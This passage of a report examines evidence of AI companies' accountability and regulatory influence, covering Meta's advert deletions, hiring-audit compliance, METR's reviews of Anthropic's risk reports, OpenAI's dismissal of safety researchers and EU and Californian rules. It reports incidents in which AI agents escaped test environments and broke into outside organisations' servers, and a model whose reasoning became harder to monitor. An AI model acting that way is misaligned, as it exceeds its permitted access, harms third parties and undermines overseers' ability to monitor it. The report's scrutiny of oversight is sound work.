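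The site allowed private testing, so companies that tested models privately broke no rule. Meta came closer to deceit with Llama 4. It advertised the score of an "experimental chat version" that ranked second, but the version it released to the public later ranked about 32nd. Meta's announcement said the high-scoring version was experimental, but many readers probably assumed they could download it. LMArena said Meta had not met its expectations for companies, and it tightened its policy.

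### Deleting what regulators search for

The clearest evidence of intent comes from a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, published in December 2025 and reprinted by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Scam adverts had flooded Facebook and Instagram in Japan, some with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify advertisers' identities.

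Meta keeps a public, searchable library of its adverts, which regulators use to look for scams. Identity Week describes how Meta staff ran common searches in the library and deleted the fraudulent adverts that appeared. The documents refer to making scam adverts "not findable" and to a "global playbook" for using similar methods in other countries. Japan did not impose the verification rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

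Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "disingenuous" to suggest that the company had set out to mislead anyone. He said that fewer scam adverts in the library meant fewer on the platform. This is true, and deleting an advert protects people who would otherwise have seen it, but the fall that regulators see can be much larger than the real one. If a country has 10,000 scam adverts, regulators' usual searches find 500 of them, and Meta deletes 450 of those, regulators see a fall of 90% when the total has fallen by 4.5%.

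If Reuters' reporters read the documents correctly, this was evidence manipulation. Meta also stood to lose a lot of revenue from stricter checks. In late 2024 it projected internally that about 10% of its yearly revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to Horwitz, one of the reporters. Meta has called that estimate rough and too inclusive. Techzine reports that Meta introduced broad verification only where the law required it, even though its own analyses showed that verification greatly reduced scams. The reporting does not establish that the deletions changed Japan's decision, since the government may have had other reasons to hold back.

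### Millions of self-reported decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large social media platforms to file a statement of reasons whenever they remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account. The European Commission publishes these statements in a database, so researchers can compare platforms in far more detail than an advert library allows.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. For example, X reported in the database that it used no automation in moderating content, but its transparency report described automated detection. The study also found that the database's format did not fully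 suit what the platforms had to report, so some inconsistencies could be honest errors.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. TikTok might have stricter rules or more harmful content, the two companies might count decisions differently, or X might have left some out. The database can't show which explanation is right, because it contains only what the platforms filed. To find missing decisions, an auditor would need a sample of posts that had disappeared from the platform, and could then check whether the platform had filed a statement for each.

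The Commission has since introduced common templates for transparency reports, which should make the two sources easier to compare. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching other duties under the same law, including those covering its advert library. Large fines for false statements in the moderation database would give platforms a stronger reason to check what they file.

### Hiring audits that employers rarely publish

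Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use software to help choose whom to hire only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

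In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, which found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that used no such software would have nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law. Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Publishing a low ratio could give rejected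 applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, whereas the fine for publishing nothing starts at $500.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The audit is strong evidence that enforcement was weak, but it doesn't show that employers deliberately hid biased software.

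Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily informative ones. The city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino include unreliable data among the problems they met in analysing published audits. Their company makes software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest, but they also know the audits unusually well.

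### Scoring promises from public documents

Seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what models can do, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

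A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models well, and it has good reason not to publish the details of its security. But it could publish an outside auditor's conclusion without helping thieves, so confidentiality only partly excuses the low scores.

The commitments also covered less than the publicity suggested. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time. Read literally, it let a company release a new model without testing it if the model only matched GPT-4. The September version compared each new model with the same company's previous best, so it also covered companies behind the leaders.

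Other scorecards use different criteria and rank the companies differently. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports. Anthropic came first with 35%. It also came first, with a C+, in a separate assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit (Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025)). SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute ranked them the other way round. DeepMind objected that SaferAI's report did not take all of its safety work into account. The objection is fair if the score is used to measure safety, since a company can raise its score by writing a better document.

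The Future of Life Institute updated its grades in December 2025 and gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. The same month, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose, reported an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had changed its questions between the two reports, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became.

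### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

An outside expert who sees a company's confidential evidence can check claims that people compiling a public scorecard have to take on trust. METR, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports about its own models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access.

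In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. To support the estimate, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way that affects all its behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

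METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The disagreement will matter more as models improve, because limited ability will stop being a reason to think the risk is low.

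Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This does not amount to deceit, because Anthropic showed METR the examples and let it publish its criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and says none of them altered its conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn it existed, so published reviews could be more favorable than the average review.

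Anthropic withheld much more from METR's next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since rivals would want to know how to do research faster, but outsiders cannot check whether every redaction served this purpose.

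METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

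By contrast, secrecy had little effect on METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and lets readers judge how far they can rely on the published evidence.

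### Errors that outside reviewers helped to find

Some of the faults in Anthropic's reports look like honest mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the mistake and, in an updated review that allowed for this, raised no further objection to how the company presented its evidence. METR still considered the survey weak evidence, partly because it was small, but accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

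A more serious mistake concerned tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

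Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident itself, which suggests an honest error. The incident also shows that preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems before outsiders examine anything. The August risk report disclosed another embarrassing problem, an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for requests about chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's framing of the incidents is harder to defend. It wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The configuration error was real, but it doesn't show whether the models realised they were attacking real systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Choosing the most flattering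 reading of true facts is a mild form of evidence manipulation if the company knows another reading is plausible, but the letter alone doesn't show what Anthropic believed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will answer their questions, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 alarmed people who want independent oversight. The dispute grew out of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

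In September a news article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and investigated (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Its security staff asked Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

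OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not authorised the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals (Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026)). It has not published details of the alleged misconduct.

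The researchers deny leaking anything, and say they never received a written explanation. Each describes a different conversation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
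- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' public letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to a manager's email account. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruitment work, and she had asked to lose it once the work was finished. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*).

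The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, also denies that there was a leak.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have used a channel that OpenAI did not allow. OpenAI may have found a real violation and punished it more harshly because the three were prominent critics. The disappearing messages prove little. They would hide a leak, but they are also a sensible precaution for anyone who discusses security, and they may have erased evidence that would have cleared the researchers. The public evidence doesn't establish either misconduct or retaliation.

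OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting the design of its models. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", told its employees not to share model architectures with METR staff. But Astra's design also mattered for safety, because it could affect whether anyone can monitor the model's reasoning. A company that treats the whole subject as secret prevents outside experts from assessing one of the risks they most need to understand.

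The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI was right about the violations. Other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so their safest response is to tell outside reviewers as little as possible. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside safety organisations, and later in October it described a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research staff assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

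Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would protect OpenAI's secrets better than leaving employees to guess, and would make it much easier to tell a real violation from a pretext.

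## Interviews, press analysis and surveys

Laws require lobbying reports and audit summaries, but a dinner with a senator or a grant to a sympathetic professor often leaves no public record. Researchers have studied this kind of influence by interviewing people who saw it and by counting how often journalists report it. Others have surveyed experts and the public about how well governments are coping with AI.

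### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, staff at six American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer, so the interviewees described the companies from outside.

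The study divides the ways companies influence officials into direct and indirect channels. The direct channels are taking part in policymaking, offering officials incentives, shaping what they know, and benefiting from shared loyalties and admiration. The indirect channels are people and organizations that officials listen to, such as academics, journalists, auditors, standards bodies and voters. The interviewer showed each expert a table of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

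| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, briefings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund, equip or promote researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of engineers and famous executives | 7 |
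| Media capture | Pay for articles, co-host events, cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or offer perks such as speaking slots | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the bodies that write rules or standards | 1 |

Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because nobody has to say anything false. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies keep attention on generated text and images and treat police or military uses of the same models as someone else's concern. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. A debate only about technical details excludes most of the people a rule affects.

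The experts also described more traditional lobbying. One said elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A think-tank executive had attended dinners where "gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". As an example of information management, a European researcher mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

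Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about industry's influence. Most were concerned that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than the excessive rules described in Stigler's theory. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

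The counts in the table show how many interviews identified a channel as important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience. Even if they had drawn 17 names at random, 10 mentions would be consistent with anywhere from about a third to four fifths of all experts naming the channel, so the ranking of academic capture above media capture means little. The experts saw a list of channels, which may have raised the high counts. It also makes the low counts more informative, because only one expert picked information overload even though it was on the list. This apparent conflict with Wagner's account of information capture may reflect different settings, since Wagner studied agencies that were writing binding rules, and in early 2024 nobody was yet enforcing any for general-purpose AI in the United States or Europe.

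### Universities and the press

Companies can influence academic research with money, jobs and computing power. University laboratories cannot afford as much computing power as large models require. The former staffer pointed out that companies can find academics who already agree with them and offer a professorship, a seat on an advisory board or relief from teaching, so they don't need to change anybody's mind. Each of those academics may be sincere, but policymakers will hear more from them than from equally qualified critics.

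The ethics researcher recalled being in a group of people at a conference who were very critical of corporate influence, and asking how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large percentage had. The story suggests that ties to industry are common but do not stop people from criticising it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that big technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. Their paper, which is scathing about those companies, appeared at one of these conferences, and the study by Wei and colleagues appeared at another. Industry money may have more effect on which projects get started. For example, researchers may not begin a project that would need a company's computers to find fault with the company's products.

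Media capture came up in seven interviews, though the current and former congressional staffers both noted that some outlets are very hostile to the technology industry. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations in AI coverage came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. These shares are weak evidence of media capture, because an article about a new product will naturally quote its maker. Stronger evidence is that journalists tended to call people from industry "experts" and people from civil society "sceptics".

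The interviews offer plausible examples of companies influencing academics and journalists, but none in which this demonstrably changed a law.

### What has changed since early 2024

Some of the experts' judgements have dated quickly. Experts identified donations as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, although another expert expected them to become one. AI groups later spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The experts also said little about weak enforcement because there were no rules to enforce at the time, but the EU and California now have some.

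One think-tank executive believed that AI companies were not yet seeking rules to keep out competitors, because they had not turned their models into successful products. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, so that reason no longer holds, and established companies have a large market to protect. This doesn't show that they are seeking such rules, but researchers should ask about it in a new round of interviews.

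The fear of weak rules has held up better, since the White House has tried to override state AI laws, though California and New York passed theirs anyway. Experts disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered in AI policy. Several predicted that it would matter once there were rules to interpret, because companies would value the people who wrote them. A new study could test this by tracking where the staff who drafted the first AI laws go to work.

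### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to list every way in which AI companies capture regulation. Seven researchers met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and combined what they found with studies of industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. Their list has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy (four mechanisms), such as lobbying and private meetings.
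- Conflicting involvement (three), such as the revolving door and officials who own shares in companies they regulate.
- Market influence (four), such as groups of companies that set standards without consulting anyone else.
- Elusion of law (six), from ignoring a law to retaliating against whistleblowers.
- Influence on knowledge and public debate (ten), such as funding research, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks.

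The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and public debate, and elusion of law. In 49 articles, they also found an argument used to justify the conduct. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of losing an AI race. The count does not separate good arguments from bad ones, so a company's valid complaint about a pointless form and another's attempt to avoid a useful safety test would both count as "red tape".

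The 100 articles came from two sources. The researchers drew 25 at random from their own collection of articles, which they had chosen because they were about regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for periods around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They narrowed the 24,629 results to relevant Reuters articles and sampled from those. The table shows how much the results depended on the source.

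| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving-door case | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Any justification | 52% | 48% |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the researchers' own collection as in the Reuters articles, so the combined rate of 12% represents neither source. The Reuters articles are the better guide to ordinary coverage, but they come from weeks when ministers and executives were making speeches about AI, and the researchers had already removed articles that were not about regulation.

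The labels also depended on who coded the articles. Two researchers coded each article separately, then compared their labels. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. In one case, a researcher labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The other disagreed, and they dropped the label after clarifying that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussions probably removed many mistakes, but a different team could easily have reached a total far from 249.

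Many of the 249 instances would not be regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model may do so without influencing any official. Another mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", can apply to a minister who reached the same view independently. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in selected news articles can't establish it.

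The press analysis also found about three mechanisms per article in early 2025, up from about two in the two earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive, or journalists may have had more to report as politicians began to call openly for deregulation. A sample of 75 articles can't separate these explanations.

The study is more useful as a source of leads. The articles contained ten high-profile revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, an official still owned part of a company while in office. A journalist or ethics office could check whether those officials made decisions that affected the value of their companies.

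### What experts expect from governments

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, which puts the same questions to a panel of experts several times and shows them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The panel rated 24 risks, including "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. This category is broader than regulatory capture because it also includes failures caused by slow parliaments.

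People rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 155 of the 272 rated governance failure. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy.

The panel estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers if companies and governments carried on as before. The paper gives a range of 14–17% across competition and governance failure, so the figure for governance failure is about 14%. Governance failure was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from governance failure fell to 5–10%.

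The 14% covers financial losses as small as $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. If a life is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times that minimum. Much of the damage from governance failure comes from other dangers it allows. One panellist gave this reason for putting the chance of catastrophe at 40%, citing a secret race to build autonomous weapons as an example. Adding the 14% to the estimates for weapons or competition would therefore count some disasters twice.

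The panel may also be too pessimistic. Many members volunteered, and people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company, and 12 for a government.

The panel also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 both for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel rated members of the public only 2 or 3 for most risks, although it considered them among the most vulnerable. One panellist wrote that companies which lobby against regulation should bear far more responsibility than they otherwise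 would.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the two most responsible groups could weaken together, because competition tempts developers to press governments for looser rules. The worry is reasonable, but the panel's ratings don't test it. The paper cites Wei and colleagues on lobbying, so its warning should not count as separate confirmation of what the 17 interviews found.

### What the public believes

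Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The table shows the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
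| The US government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by five points overall. It rose by 20 points among Democrats but fell by nine among Republicans. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the current administration rather than the long-term ability of public agencies to oversee AI. Overall distrust of companies did not change, but Republicans again became more trusting and Democrats less.

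In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. If both surveys are accurate, at least about a third of Americans must want further regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well. These views are compatible, since someone might want an independent agency or stricter laws because they distrust the people now in charge.

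Polls like these make it harder to claim that the public wants AI companies left alone, but they don't show that a legislature acted against the public interest by rejecting a particular bill. Respondents who said there was "too little" regulation could have wanted anything from warning labels on chatbots to a ban on new models, and the question didn't mention the drawbacks of regulation.

### Lobbying in the interviews and in the news

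Advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews, while lobbying appeared in only about two of the 75 Reuters articles. This is unsurprising because reporters at a summit write about speeches, while people at think tanks hear about private meetings. Someone who read only the news might conclude that companies influence policy mainly by talking in public. The interviews are also incomplete, because the interviewer did not ask about breaking the law as a channel of influence, although it was one of the most common themes in the articles.

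Even when the methods produce the same finding, they may be repeating the same information. Two of the interviewed experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved with Mistral and lobbied for looser rules in the EU AI Act. Birhane and colleagues also mention his move to Mistral. But the press had covered the story in 2023, so all of them may have read about it there.

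None of these methods can show whether O's lobbying changed the Act. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the French government wanted before O joined Mistral, how the drafts changed afterwards and why the other countries accepted the changes. France might have tried to protect its leading AI company even without a former minister's lobbying.

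## Case reports: laws and company commitments that were weakened or tightened

Comparing successive versions of a law or company policy can show what changed and when, but it rarely shows why. Lawmakers may drop a requirement because a company lobbied them, because rival countries have nothing like it, because they learned it wouldn't work, or because they needed a few more votes. The order of events can make some of these explanations more likely than others, and so can a stated reason that fits only some of the changes.

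### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the European Commission published the final text that July. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants commented.

The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk for companies to examine, including large-scale discrimination. The third made four compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final code keeps the four and requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides whether discrimination by its own model is serious enough to count. The code also requires outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, except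 when a model is at least as safe as a comparable one or when the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it could reward a company for offering evaluators unattractive terms.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The US government also objected to the code, but its letter came in April 2025, after the third draft, so it can't explain the change on discrimination. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for demanding strict rules, which makes capture of the drafters less plausible. There was also a legal argument for the change, since the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

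The industry didn't get everything it wanted in the final code, either. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act. To find out whether companies caused the change on discrimination, a researcher would need the participants' comments on each draft and the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

### The digital omnibus

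In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments. It described the package as "targeted simplification measures", according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

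The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The table combines the Act's original dates with the new ones in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

| Duty | Original start | New start |
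|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The extra time for labels has therefore just run out, while both delays for high-risk systems are still running. Job applicants and others assessed by such software lose 16 months of protection. Some will lose more, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay also postpones this cut-off, so a recruitment system first sold in early 2027 may never have to comply.

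The omnibus also strengthened the Act in places. It bans explicit deepfakes, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes, and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. This was a good reason, because the standards were late. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but finishing the standards early will no longer bring the duties forward.

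The companies' letter may have helped change the Commission's mind, though they got a shorter delay than they asked for, and only for high-risk systems. Ordinary politics explains the change at least as well. The Commission that took office in December 2024 made competitiveness its main theme, and it proposed similar packages to simplify rules in other fields, such as sustainability reporting.

The standards committee's minutes would help settle the question. If industry members slowed the drafting and their employers then cited the missing standards as a reason for delay, the case for regulatory capture would be much stronger. It would also be hard to attribute a request for another postponement in 2027 to missing standards if the standards were finished by then.

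### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a much lighter successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, is weaker in similar ways than the version passed in June 2025.

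| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation (30% for repeat violations) | $1 million | $10 million ($30 million for repeat violations) | $1 million ($3 million for repeat violations) |

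SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

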